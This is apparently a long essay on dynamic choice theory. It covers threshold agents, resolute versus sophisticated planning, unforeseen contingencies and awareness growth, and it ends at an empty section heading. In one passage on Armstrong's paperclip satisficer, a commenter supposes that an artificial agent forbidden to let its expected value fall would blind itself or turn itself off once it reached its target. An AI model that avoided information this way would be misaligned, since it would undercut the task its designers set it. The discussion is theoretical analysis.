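# When plans run out: unforeseen events and the cost of rigidity for agents committed to a plan made in advance

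## Threshold agents, plans made in advance, and what a plan can leave out

Dynamic choice theory studies decisions an agent makes one after another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, the central difficulty is that a series of choices can serve a person badly even though each choice looked sensible at the time. The textbook case is the money pump. Alex has $100 and prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A. He will pay a dollar for each trade to a computer he prefers. After three trades, he owns the computer he started with and has $97.

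A common remedy is to choose a whole plan at the start and then follow it. This can work well in textbook problems, which come with a full list of what might happen. In practice, the planner has to write that list and may get it wrong. The plan may then have no instruction for what happens, or it may have one that can no longer be carried out or that made sense only because the planner misread the situation. An agent committed to the plan then needs a further rule for what to do.

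The difficulty is serious for agents that settle for "good enough". The way they evaluate gambles makes them liable to reverse their own choices, so they have an obvious reason to want a plan made in advance.

### The threshold rule

A threshold agent finds a gamble acceptable if and only if the gamble's expected value (the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability) reaches a fixed level, and it is indifferent among acceptable gambles. If the threshold is 10, a sure payoff of 10 is acceptable, as is an even chance of 0 or 20, because its expected value is also 10. A sure 8 is unacceptable. The agent is indifferent between a sure 10 and a sure 1,000 because both reach the threshold.

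Satisficing, the usual name for settling for good enough, covers two different rules. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagined an artificial agent that values paperclips and has a target of 9 in expectation, so it is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having built ten. A commenter under the post contrasted it with an agent that values paperclips only up to the ninth. If both are offered a 10<sup>-100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, Armstrong's agent accepts because the expected number is 10. The other agent counts the prize as 9, finds the gamble nearly worthless and takes nine sure paperclips instead. This second agent is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility whose utility has a ceiling. Only Armstrong's agent is a threshold agent, and only it has the trouble described below.

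The trouble comes from breaking the independence axiom, one of the conditions behind standard expected utility theory. *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, by Lotito, gives a version due to the economist Paul Samuelson. The lottery [A, p; Q, 1−p] yields A with probability p and Q otherwise. The axiom says that A is at least as good as B if and only if [A, p; Q, 1−p] is at least as good as [B, p; Q, 1−p], for every positive p and every Q. The idea is that a prize common to both lotteries should not affect which one is preferred.

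Lotito does not apply the axiom to a threshold agent, but doing so takes only a short argument. Let A be a sure 10, B a sure 8 and Q a sure 20, with p equal to one half. A meets the threshold and B does not, so the agent strictly prefers A. Mixing each with Q gives gambles with expected values of 15 and 14. Both meet the threshold, so the agent is indifferent between them. The axiom then implies that the agent is also indifferent between a sure 10 and a sure 8, which contradicts its strict preference for the 10.

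This violation is milder than the one in the Allais paradox, where many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but reverse that preference when each option comes with only an 11 per cent chance, and nothing otherwise. Lotito sets out the economist Mark Machina's argument that anyone whose preference reverses this way will plan on one option and then, on reaching the choice, take the other. A threshold agent's preference becomes a tie instead, so the agent *may* plan on the worse option and then abandon it, depending on how it breaks the tie. That is a weaker objection, but such ties are easy to produce, because mixing any two options with a large enough third prize makes both pass the threshold.

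### The coin example

An agent faces a fair coin toss that pays 20 on heads and gives it a choice between 8 and 12 on tails. Before the toss, the agent registers for free which of the two it will take on tails. After the toss, it can change its registration for a fee of 2.

The plan "take 8 on tails" is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 8 = 14, and "take 12 on tails" is worth 16. Both are above the threshold of 10, so the agent is indifferent between them. Suppose it registers the plan to take 8, perhaps because that option came first on the form.

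The coin lands tails. An agent that now re-evaluates its position can no longer get the 20, and a sure 8 falls short of its threshold of 10. It therefore pays the fee of 2 to switch to the 12, which leaves it with 10 and just meets the threshold. But it could have chosen the 12 for free at the start. If it had registered the 12 then, it would have done just as well on heads and better by 2 on tails.

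The fee cannot go higher, because at 3 switching would yield 9, neither option would meet the threshold, and the threshold rule does not rank unacceptable options. The agent pays only once, for something it could have had for free, so it is not a money pump in the strict sense. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) reserves that term for someone who pays a fee and returns to a decision position they have already faced, as Alex does.

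The threshold agent's tastes do not change along the way, unlike those in the older examples in the literature. Lotito retells one from the economist Peter Hammond, in which a person wants to try an addictive drug and then quit, but after starting would rather go on. Addiction changes what that person wants, whereas the threshold agent wants an expected value of at least 10 both before and after the toss. The toss changes which payoffs go into the average. Before it, the 20 on heads made up for a poor result on tails, and after tails it no longer does.

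One could try to stop the reversal by forbidding the agent to let its expected value drop below the threshold. But a commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that the agent would then blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached the target, because its expectation cannot fall if the agent gets no new information. In the coin example, it would register the 8 and refuse to look at the coin.

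### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Lotito distinguishes three ways of handling a conflict between a plan and a later evaluation. The definitions come from work on changing tastes and on Allais-type preferences, and applying them to the coin example extends that work.

A naive agent (Lotito calls it "myopic") treats each choice separately and picks whatever looks acceptable at that point. This is the agent that registers the 8, changes its mind after tails and pays.

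A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and picks only plans it will carry out. It foresees that it would not settle for the 8 after tails, so it rules out "take 8 on tails".

A resolute agent carries out its plan even where it would now choose otherwise, so if it registered the 8, it takes the 8.

| Agent | Registers | After tails | Payoff on tails | Expected value of its conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
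| Naive | 8 | pays 2, takes the 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Sophisticated, with a rule against needless fees | 12 | takes the 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Resolute | 8 | takes the 8 | 8 | 14 |

The sophisticated agent's entry needs a qualification that matters more for threshold agents than for others. Foresight rules out registering the 8 and then taking it, but the agent can still register the 8 intending to pay 2 to switch, and it would carry out that plan. The plan is worth 15, and registering the 12 is worth 16. Both meet the threshold, and the threshold rule ranks neither above the other. So a sophisticated threshold agent never departs from its plan, but it may plan to waste the fee unless it has a separate rule for breaking ties.

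Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, found a related need in a general setting. Robert Strotz had described the sophisticated planner as choosing "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". Siniscalchi's formal version uses separate axioms for correct foresight and for breaking ties. Combining them would bring back a close relative of the independence axiom, under conditions that nearly all the standard alternatives to expected utility satisfy. Ties matter little for most agents, but a threshold agent faces one whenever two options both pass, and Strotz's "best" then gives it little basis for choosing between them.

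The resolute agent avoids the reversal because it keeps evaluating the whole plan after part of it is no longer possible. The naive agent treats the situation after tails as a new problem containing only the 8 and the 12. Machina rejected the assumption behind this approach, which he called consequentialism. On his view, the risk an agent has already run is "gone in the sense of consumed" but still relevant. The 8 on tails is still one half of the gamble, worth 14, that the agent accepted. In the formal terms of *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, the resolute agent's choice at a node depends on data outside the part of the tree that remains.

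As the table shows, resolution leaves the agent with 8, less than the naive agent has after paying its fee. Averaged over both sides of the coin, the resolute agent gets 14 and the naive agent 15. This is partly due to the tie-break, since a resolute agent that had happened to register the option worth 12 would have kept to it just as firmly and averaged 16. But the naive agent can correct a poor tie-break later by paying its fee, and the resolute agent cannot.

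Commitment can also help a threshold agent. Another commenter on Armstrong's post gave the example of Sally, whose threshold is 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes through to a round where the host offers her 9 and, if she refuses, 10. If she chose step by step, she would accept the 9, so she would average only 8.5 from the start. The plan "refuse the 9 and take the 10" averages exactly 9. Only this plan meets her threshold, so she must choose it if she evaluates whole plans. In the coin example, the plan has 4 units to spare, and the agent can let the whole shortfall fall on tails. Whether the general arguments for resolution outweigh such losses is a separate question; what follows assumes that the agent has committed itself.

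### Four ways a plan can fail

An ex-ante plan is a full set of instructions, chosen before events unfold, for every point the agent foresees. Lotito defines a plan as a complete specification of future choices under the different chance events. Such a plan is complete only relative to a decision tree, which decision theorists usually take as given. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) instead treat the tree as the agent's own fallible prediction of what it will learn and what choices it will have.

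The requirement to keep to a plan is also conditional. Lotito defines consistency over time as requiring the agent to carry out its plan in the absence of new information or involuntary error. Tails is not new information in this sense, because the plan already covers it. When the decision tree turns out to be wrong, the condition no longer holds, and how far the agent must still keep to its plan depends on what went wrong.

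The agent may have thought of an event, judged it unlikely and left it out of the plan to save effort. Suppose it knew that the coin might land on its edge, put the chance at one in ten thousand and wrote no instruction for that case. If the coin does land on its edge, the plan gives no guidance. The agent still has everything it needs to work out a response, because it had considered the event and had a probability for it.

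Or the agent may never have conceived of the event. Suppose the operator calls off the toss and instead offers each player a share in the business, debts included. The agent's picture of the game didn't include this possibility, so the plan has no instruction on whether to accept. Such an event is an unforeseen contingency in the strict sense, and becoming able to think about it is called awareness growth.

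An instruction can also become impossible to follow. Suppose the coin lands tails and the agent goes to collect the 8, but the operator has run out of that prize. The plan has a clear instruction for tails, but the agent cannot follow it, however resolute it is. It has to choose again, as it does when the plan has no instruction at all. This forced re-planning raises the question of which threshold the new choice must meet.

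The remaining failure is harder to notice because nothing in the situation forces the agent to stop. The coin lands tails, and the agent can take the 8 as planned. But the coin was never fair, and heads comes up one time in ten. The plan was therefore worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2, which was below the threshold from the beginning. (It passes only if the probability of heads is at least one in six.) An agent that reopens its plan only when it has to will follow this one to the end.

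These failures can overlap. The operator may run out of the 8 because of an event that the agent had foreseen, dismissed or never imagined, and a model is often mistaken because it leaves out a possibility. The distinctions still matter because what the agent can do next depends on whether it has an instruction, whether it can obey it, and whether it has a probability to reason from.

The nearest published classification is Steele and Stefánsson's, which sorts cases by what an agent learns rather than by what happens to its instructions. They ask whether the agent had planned to learn something and whether the content was familiar. In their main example, a conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. She thinks a drought is as likely as not. Her credence (her degree of belief) that the moth will eat the cactus is 0.6 if there is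 a drought and 0.9 if there is not, which makes 0.75 overall. If she unexpectedly hears that there is a drought, she has learned something familiar that she had not planned to learn, and she can simply move to 0.6. The coin on its edge is a case of this kind. If instead she sees the moth settle on a native plant and realises for the first time that the moth might itself become a pest, she has learned something unfamiliar that she had not planned to learn. The operator's offer is a case of this second kind. Their scheme also covers an agent that expects to discover something it cannot yet describe. It has no separate category for an instruction that has become impossible, because that is a fact about what the agent can do, not about what it has learned.

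### Why an unconceived event is not just an unlikely one

Unawareness of an event differs in kind from uncertainty about it, even when the uncertain agent gives the event a tiny probability or zero. The standard rule for learning shows the difference. When an agent learns A, its new credence in any proposition B should be its old credence in B given A, which is P(A and B) divided by P(A). The rule applies only if the agent had already assigned A a probability and that probability was above zero. An unlikely event meets both conditions. An event with probability zero fails the second, though the agent has at least considered it and ruled it out. An unconceived event fails the first, because the agent never assigned it a probability, so there is nothing to update.

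Steele and Stefánsson conclude that awareness growth changes the space of possibilities, whereas ordinary learning only shifts probability among the possibilities already in it. They distinguish two forms. In expansion, the agent adds a possibility that excludes all those it already had, as when a tenant who had considered only whether the rent would rise or stay the same realises that the landlord might sell the flat. In refinement, the agent splits an old possibility into finer ones. Steele and Stefánsson do not put it this way, but the two forms cause different problems for a plan. After expansion, the plan tends to have no instruction for the new possibility, which lies outside its existing branches. After refinement, the old instruction still applies to each of the finer branches, but it may no longer be a good one for all of them.

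By their standard, an agent is aware of a possibility if it could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. So an agent that knows operators sometimes cancel games, but did not think of it while planning, counts as unaware for that decision. This makes unawareness much more common than examples from the history of science would suggest. It also means that an observer cannot always identify what an agent is unaware of by listing its beliefs. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) proves, for its own formal model, that no definition of unawareness in terms of knowledge and belief will work. It constructs two cases in which the agent knows and believes exactly the same things but is fully aware in only one.

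The coin example shows how this affects a threshold. At the start, heads and tails each have a probability of one half. Suppose that just before the toss the agent realises that the operator might call it off. Any probability the agent gives to this new event must be taken from heads and tails. The best-known proposal for how to do this is reverse Bayesianism, which *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) credits to the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. It requires the agent to keep the ratios between its old probabilities fixed. If the agent gives the new event a probability of one tenth, heads and tails drop to 0.45 each, and the plan "take 8 on tails" is worth 12.6 + 0.1v, where v is the value of whatever happens if the operator cancels. The plan still passes unless v is below −26, but the rule does not determine the one tenth or v. Steele and Stefánsson use counterexamples to argue that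 rationality does not always require even the fixed ratios.

Not everyone accepts that unawareness needs special treatment. An agent might reserve some probability for a catch-all proposition such as "something else happens", then divide it up like any other possibility as it makes discoveries. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a proposition covering all the ways the world might be that it cannot articulate, and they add that many agents do not suspect that anything is missing. De Canson defends the orthodox picture in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. She holds that the argument against catch-alls fails and that awareness growth is always refinement, an increase in the subject's capacity to tell possibilities apart.

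If de Canson is right, the agent in the coin example did have a probability for what the operator did, as part of "something else". That would be a considerable gain for a theory of belief, but it helps a planner less, because "something else" has no definite payoff to use in calculating expected value and no definite set of options to choose from. The agent could at most have planned a general response to it, such as to stop and think again, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.

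## The case for keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen, who introduced resolute choice, defends it as a way of avoiding waste. *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen 1993) starts from Ulysses, who wants to sail past the Sirens but expects to change his mind once he hears them. On one reading, the song overpowers his will, as an addictive drug might. On the other, he reassesses his options at each point by what he wants at that point, so he drops his plan even though he has learned nothing new. McClennen's argument concerns only the second reading, which also fits the threshold agent after tails, because nothing has overpowered that agent and its plan already covered tails.

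### Cooperation between earlier and later selves

A sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast. McClennen accepts that this works but points to its drawbacks. Someone who pays a helper to carry out his instructions spends money that both his earlier and his later self would rather keep. He also gives up some freedom, and he may be unable to free himself if something happens that he did not fully anticipate, as Ulysses would be if his crew mutinied. An agent that could carry out its own plan without such measures would get the same result without these drawbacks. So McClennen, the main defender of resolution, counts the inability to adapt as a fault of precommitment.

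He supports this with an observation by the economist Menahem Yaari. If a person's preferences change over time, the earlier and later selves are formally like two players in a game, and players who each look after only themselves often reach an outcome that is worse for both than another they could have reached. The selves of a sophisticated agent play this way, whereas a resolute agent coordinates with its later self.

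McClennen admits that resolution could mean that the earlier self tyrannises the later one, but he sets that kind aside. His resolute agent applies a test of "intrapersonal optimality" and rejects a plan if another available plan would serve one of its selves better without serving another worse. The chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, explains that the agent must be able to defend the plan both when planning and when choosing. The later self then has its own incentive to cooperate, because coordination saves resources that it values too.

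McClennen does not discuss threshold agents, but his test would change the result in the coin example. The plan to take 8 fails the test because the earlier self is indifferent between the two plans and the later self strictly prefers the 12. McClennen's resolute agent would therefore never have adopted that plan. The resolute agent that ended up with 8 in the earlier table was resolute only in the weaker sense that it kept whatever plan it had adopted.

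This helps the case for resolution but also narrows it. Expected value is an average, so improving any branch of a plan improves the whole plan. The plan with the highest expected value therefore never requires a later self to accept less, in expected value, than the best it could still get. If a threshold agent's later self has to make that sacrifice, the agent could have chosen a better plan at the start. In McClennen's main cases, preferences change, and choosing more carefully at the start does not remove the conflict. A threshold agent needs resolve mostly to stop a later self from settling too early. Sally, for instance, has to refuse 9 paperclips and wait for the 10, although 9 would satisfy her by then. Her later self gives up little by waiting, because 10 satisfies it as well.

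### Risks already borne

According to Lotito, Machina regarded the charge of dynamic inconsistency as one of the most "formidable" arguments against alternatives to expected utility theory. He replied that an agent that still counts the risks it has run faces the same comparison as at the start, so it has no reason to rank the prospects differently. This defence does not depend on the agent's earlier and later selves cooperating.

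Lotito treats Machina's and McClennen's models as substantially equivalent, but they differ for a threshold agent. After tails, the whole gamble passes the threshold whether the agent keeps the 8 or pays to switch, so the agent is indifferent. Machina's method removes its reason for paying the fee but gives it no reason to refuse. McClennen's agent treats its plan as settling the matter. To rule out needless switching, a threshold agent needs either McClennen's kind of commitment or a rule that breaks ties in favour of the plan.

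Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, prove a general version of Machina's point. If an agent holds fixed what she would have done had events gone differently, which they call resolute conditioning, a plan that was best at the start remains best at every later point. In their example, an investor will choose between a wind farm and a small nuclear reactor after a presidential election. Suppose her favourite plan is to build the wind farm whoever wins, and the Republican wins. She holds fixed that she would have built the wind farm after a Democratic win, so she compares "wind farm either way" with "reactor after a Republican win, wind farm after a Democratic one". She already made that comparison before the election and preferred the first.

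The converse can fail, because an agent may never wish to depart from its plan even though a better plan was available. Grant and colleagues show that a condition called decomposability is exactly what rules this out. Roughly, the condition is that if an agent would gain nothing by changing only what it does if an event happens, and nothing by changing only what it does if the event doesn't happen, it would also gain nothing by changing both.

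Threshold agents violate this condition, although Grant and colleagues do not consider them. Suppose an agent will choose between 6 and 12 after a fair coin toss, whichever way the coin lands, and it accepts only plans with an expected value of at least 10. A plan to take 6 either way is worth 6. Switching to 12 on one side raises the value to 9, which is still too low, while switching on both sides raises it to 12, which is enough. An agent that reviewed its plan one branch at a time would find no acceptable improvement and would keep a plan that misses its threshold. Resolution therefore protects a threshold agent only if the agent compared whole plans before committing to one.

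### The objection that only what lies ahead should count

Critics reply that a rational agent should ask only what it can still achieve. The formal version of this idea, separability, requires an agent at any point in a decision tree to choose as it would if the rest of the tree were a new problem with no history. In the coin example, an agent starting afresh after tails would reject the 8 and pay for the 12, so separability forbids keeping the 8.

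The principle has considerable support. The economist Peter Hammond argued that acts should be valued only by their consequences. Lotito reports that Hammond derived the independence axiom from a formal version of that idea and a consistency condition. On this view, an agent that violates independence is already at fault, and keeping to its plan only hides the problem.

McClennen considers several arguments for separability, the requirement that an agent choose at each point as it would in a new problem. One is that only present preferences can cause present actions, since causes do not act at a distance. He answers that an agent may now prefer to do what it earlier intended. But he accepts that assuming such a preference would be ad hoc, so he needs to show that the agent has a reason to honour its plan. Another argument is that consistency simply requires separability. McClennen replies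 that intuition cannot settle the matter, because after forty years of debate many people have the opposite intuition.

His main reply is that decision theorists tell naive agents to become sophisticated because sophisticated agents do better, and by the same standard sophisticated agents should become resolute, since resolute agents don't have to give anything up to precommit. It would be odd if a fully rational agent ended up with less money, freedom and flexibility than one with a useful kind of "irrationality".

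David Gauthier gives a parallel answer for cooperation between people. McClennen, in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, summarises Gauthier's thesis that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme even when another action would maximise one's own utility. A game in McClennen's 1993 article illustrates the benefit of being resolute. The first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 3, or let the second player move. If both then cooperate, each gets 4. But the first player moves last, and a first player who decides afresh at that point would take 5, leaving the second with 1. The second player would foresee this and protect herself, which would leave both with 2, so the first player ends the game at once and each gets 3. If the first player were resolute, and the second knew it, both would get 4.

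Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, disputes this reply's assumption that a way of choosing is rational if it produces better results. He takes up the philosopher David Velleman's argument that finding the correct procedure for choosing is a theoretical question. If it were a practical choice, the agent would need a procedure for making it, presumably the same one that is in dispute. Verbeek concludes that success is neither necessary nor sufficient for a procedure to be rational, and that naive, sophisticated and resolute planning can each be acceptable in some circumstances.

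*Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* (2008) likewise holds that arguments from bad results give only conditional advice. They show which constraints an agent should satisfy if it wants to avoid bad results without acting as one unified agent ("disunification"), but not that those constraints are inherently rational. The philosopher Isaac Levi goes further and denies that such arguments have any force for choices made at different times. If Levi is right, McClennen loses his main reply, and those who use the same kind of argument against naive choice lose that argument too.

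Velleman's point seems strong against the claim that resolution is rational *because* it benefits the agent. It is weaker against the more modest claim that resolute people avoid certain losses, which someone deciding which habit to form can accept without deciding what rationality is. McClennen's own conclusion is also fairly modest. He says that his argument does not show resolution to be rational in every case, and that the argument is weaker when an agent doubts its own capacity to choose rationally.

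### Compromises with the later self

Wlodek Rabinowicz tried to keep the benefits of a plan without asking anyone to act against their present judgment. His *Wise Choice on Dynamic Decision-Making Without Independence* (1997) addresses the charge that agents who violate independence will start plans they won't finish. His wise agent predicts its own later choices, as a sophisticated agent does, but rejects separability, so the risks it has already run can affect how it evaluates them. According to Verbeek, Rabinowicz calls a plan "performable" if the agent will have no reason to deviate after starting it.

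By that test, a wise threshold agent could register the 8. After tails it would still count the 20 it might have won, so it would have no reason to pay the fee. It does not need willpower, because it never acts against its own evaluation. But it has no reason to prefer the 12 at registration, so it may end up with the worse plan.

In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jean-Yves Jaffray looks for ways to share authority among an agent's successive selves. He calls a plan chosen at the start and never revised a "dictatorship of the initial Self". Such a plan may also be impractical to find, since the agent would have to compare every possible strategy, and there can be too many to manage even in medium-sized problems.

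His weakest form of cooperation relies on dominance. One strategy dominates another if it yields at least as much whatever happens and more in at least one case. Each self agrees to make only decisions that belong to at least one undominated strategy. This is enough to protect the agent from money pumps and to ensure that it never pays to avoid information. The final strategy can still be dominated, because it can combine decisions from different undominated strategies.

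To prevent that, Jaffray has the agent work backwards from the end of the tree and choose only among undominated complete strategies. This always succeeds if later selves will accept any sacrifice. Jaffray considers that unrealistic, so he assumes that each self will accept a continuation only if it is no more than a fixed amount worse than the best one that self knows it can secure. The procedure can then fail, because every candidate strategy may be unacceptable to at least one self.

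The dominance rule is useful for a threshold agent, though Jaffray did not design it for one. Planning to take 12 on tails gives the same result on heads as planning to take 8, and a better result on tails. The rule therefore excludes the 8 at registration, which breaks the tie that the threshold rule leaves. Jaffray's limit on how much a later self will give up would matter if the agent had registered the 8 anyway. The agent could then pay the fee and end up with 10, so keeping the 8 means giving up 2. A later self would keep to the plan if its limit were 3, but not if it were 1.

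### Whether people can keep to a plan

Jaffray admits that it is not obvious why later selves should cooperate. He answers that they belong to the same decision maker, so they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, judges each rule by three standards: whether it avoids irrational choices, whether people can and do follow it, and whether they can carry out the calculations. She finds that sophistication does fairly well on the last two but has problems with the first, and that resolution has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

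Etchart-Vincent also notes that people often support their resolve with outside help. The potential addict in Hammond's example might arrange for help with stopping in time. Etchart-Vincent calls this resolute precommitment, because the person is seeking help to carry out the plan they really prefer. McClennen wanted resolution to work without such help, so these examples give his version little support.

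The question is hard to test experimentally because a plan exists only in the person's mind. In 2002, Etchart-Vincent described experimental studies of dynamic choice as scarce and hard to interpret. She proposed a test that compares a person's choices in two versions of the same problem. In one, the person makes some decisions after learning how a chance event turned out. In the other, the person makes all the decisions beforehand. If the choices match, the person is dynamically consistent. Matching choices alone do not show that the person is resolute, because someone who maximises expected utility would also choose the same way in both versions, without any resolve.

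The test also requires the experimenter to draw the tree in advance, including every chance event and option. It can show whether people keep to a plan when a foreseen event makes it unattractive, but not what they do when something happens that the plan does not cover.

### What the guarantee requires

The arguments for resolution also need a complete decision tree. The investor in the example by Grant and colleagues assumes that only two election results are possible. If a court annulled the election, her plan to build the wind farm whoever won would not cover that case. Machina's method depends on the tree too, because the agent has to know the payoff and probability of each branch that did not happen.

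The tree must also correctly show which options will be available, and the agent must not think of new possibilities while carrying out the plan, since the original comparison of plans did not include them.

*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) argues that even the usual models of unawareness assume too much, because they typically rely on a universal set of states large enough to contain any decision model the agent might consider. The paper instead studies "enlivened" decision trees, which grow over time in ways that nobody can accurately model in full detail. An agent facing such a tree cannot make a complete plan, however long it deliberates.

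McClennen holds that a resolute agent may deviate from its plan when it acquires new information about outcomes. Being resolute, he writes, "does not mean being unconditionally committed to never deviate from a chosen plan." The agent is bound only if it adopted the plan for its expected outcome and events unfold as it expected.

So a resolute agent in McClennen's sense may depart from its plan when the operator runs out of the 8, or when it discovers that the coin is biased, because the plan no longer has the outcome it expected. It may not depart merely because the coin landed tails. It is less clear whether it may depart if the coin lands on its edge, since it had considered that event but did not expect it. An agent that follows an obsolete instruction to the end is more rigid than McClennen recommends. But his condition only determines when the agent may depart from the plan, not what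 it should do next.

### Three ways to fill the gap

A defender of resolution could extend the plan in several ways. To compare them, suppose the agent has registered the 8 and the coin lands tails, but the operator has no 8 left. He offers a free 7 instead, and the agent can still pay 2 to switch to the 12, which would leave it with 10.

One approach is to include a catch-all clause, an instruction for anything the plan does not otherwise cover. McClennen's account of rules offers a model. He borrows John Rawls's distinction between maxims, which people may set aside when the reasons behind them favor doing something else, and the rules of a practice, under which people give up deciding case by case. Even a practice can have a procedure for changing its rules, and rules typically govern that procedure too. A plan could contain such a procedure from the start.

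The clause's usefulness depends on its content. With "Accept whatever costs no fee", the agent takes the 7, and with "Choose again by the threshold rule", it pays for the 12. The agent follows its plan in both cases, but the second clause lets it do exactly what it would have done without a plan, so it is only nominally resolute.

Alternatively, the agent could follow the feasible policy closest to the original. This seems more faithful to the plan, but the agent needs a way to measure closeness. If it compares payoffs, it takes the 7 over the 10 because 7 is closer to 8, even though 10 would be an improvement. If it considers the plan's purpose, which was to find an acceptable gamble, the two options are equally close because both make the gamble acceptable. With the 20 on heads, the gamble is worth 13.5 if the agent takes the 7 and 15 if it pays for the 12.

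The agent could also keep to the plan wherever the plan gives a usable instruction and decide afresh only where it does not. This changes the plan least and fits McClennen's condition well, but the result depends on what the agent compares with its threshold. If the agent considers only what lies ahead, the 7 does not meet the threshold and the agent pays the fee. If it still counts the 20 on heads, as Machina recommends, either option is acceptable.

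| Rule | What the agent takes | Payoff on tails | Average with the 20 on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-all: accept whatever costs no fee | the 7 | 7 | 13.5 |
| Catch-all: choose again by the threshold rule | the 12, for a fee | 10 | 15 |
| Closest fit by payoff | the 7 | 7 | 13.5 |
| Decide afresh, counting only what lies ahead | the 12, for a fee | 10 | 15 |
| Decide afresh, counting the whole gamble | either | 7 or 10 | 13.5 or 15 |

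Deciding afresh only at the gap seems the most defensible of these rules, because it doesn't apply the plan to cases the plan doesn't cover and needs no measure of closeness. But it makes the agent's conduct depend on whether the 8 happens to be available. If it is, the resolute agent takes it and refuses to pay. If the 8 has gone, an agent that looks only ahead pays the fee that its commitment was meant to avoid, and ends up 2 better off than if the 8 had been there.

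Counting the whole gamble works here because the agent still knows what heads would have paid and how likely it was. If the operator instead calls off the toss and offers a share in his business, the original gamble included no such event, and the agent has no agreed way to weigh the offer against the branches it planned for. The closest-fit rule is little help either, because those branches have little in common with the offer. A catch-all clause still gives an instruction, but the agent wrote it without this offer in mind.

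## The case for reopening the plan when something new is discovered

Other writers build the option of reopening a plan into the commitment itself. They think a commitment should hold against temptations the agent foresaw, but lapse when the agent becomes aware of possibilities it hadn't considered. In the coin example, the agent would keep to the plan if the coin landed tails, but would reopen it if the operator offered a share in his business.

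### Plans that leave questions open

Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as parts of plans that are incomplete from the start. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he gives two reasons for making such plans instead of deciding everything at the last minute. Deliberation takes time, so people who settle some questions in advance can reason about them more carefully than they could on the spot. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities.

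In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but has not decided how to get to the airport. Because he intends to fly, he has to choose a way to get there, and his other plans limit his options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then, so he can take a taxi or a bus afterwards. He compares those two on speed, convenience and cost, without reconsidering whether to go home.

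Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that plans can also leave whole stretches of time open. Someone may have the day planned until mid-afternoon, then nothing planned until they collect a child from school. The three argue for leaving things open because the world may change in ways an agent cannot anticipate, so detailed plans for the distant future are often wasted effort.

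Bratman expects plans to have gaps and treats filling them as part of carrying out the plan, whereas a gap in an ex-ante plan is a defect. His account helps most when the agent has settled on an end and lacks only the means. It helps less with the operator's offer, because the agent never settled on an end from which it could work out whether it wants to own part of a business.

### When to reconsider

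A partial plan saves effort only if the agent leaves it alone most of the time. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems desirable, which someone has no general reason to act on once their view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison leaves out the effort of reconsidering an intention, which may include reworking other plans that have come to depend on it.

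Nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe they cannot do, so if the operator has run out of the 8, the agent has to reconsider. Other news, such as a further reason in favour of the plan, gives it no cause to reconsider. The harder cases lie in between. Bratman imagines arriving at a theatre to find that the tickets cost more than he expected, or learning on the way there about a string quartet concert. He can still see the play in either case, but the higher price weakens his reasons for seeing it, and the concert gives him a reason to do something else.

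In such a case, reconsidering is worthwhile only if it would change his mind and the improvement would outweigh the time and effort of thinking it over. If it would change his mind but take more time and effort than the improvement is worth, he can reasonably go to the play, even though he would have chosen the concert had he started from scratch.

Bratman does not discuss threshold agents, and his test becomes ambiguous when applied to one. Suppose the agent has registered the 8, the coin lands tails and the operator unexpectedly waives the fee for switching to the 12. The waiver gives the agent a reason to reconsider only if it looks ahead, ignoring the 20 on heads, and if deliberating reduces its payoff by no more than 2. A larger reduction would leave it with less than 10 even if it switched to the 12.

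People cannot run this test every time something changes, because that would take up the effort the plan was meant to save. Instead, they rely on habits that make them stop and think in some circumstances and carry on in others. Bratman therefore counts a habit as reasonable if its expected long-term effect on the satisfaction of the person's rational desires exceeds "an appropriate threshold", and holds that someone who keeps to an intention out of a reasonable habit acts reasonably. This is itself a threshold rule, so an agent could reasonably keep a habit of ignoring most discoveries even when a more alert habit would have taken no more effort.

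Bratman limits this defence to cases where the agent does not stop to deliberate, because he wants to avoid what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which is following a rule even when you can see that breaking it would do more good. He contrasts his version with an unrestricted one that he finds suggested in McClennen's work, though he conjectures that that one may suit the design of artificial planners better.

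Bratman, Israel and Pollack had already sketched such a design. When a new option comes up, a filter checks whether it is compatible with the agent's existing plans. The agent deliberates about compatible options and normally ignores the rest. A second mechanism, the filter override, lists conditions under which the agent still weighs an incompatible option against what it had planned. The plans no longer limit deliberation if the override is too sensitive, but the agent misses important changes if it is not sensitive enough. Later experiments with bold and cautious agents tried to measure that balance.

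The designer has to write the override's conditions in advance, so an unforeseen event can trigger it only if they are general enough to cover it. "Reconsider if the operator runs out of a prize" doesn't help when the operator offers a share in his business. "Reconsider if an option appears that is not on the list" would work, but it would also make the agent deliberate again over every new option, however trivial.

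### Revising only after a surprise

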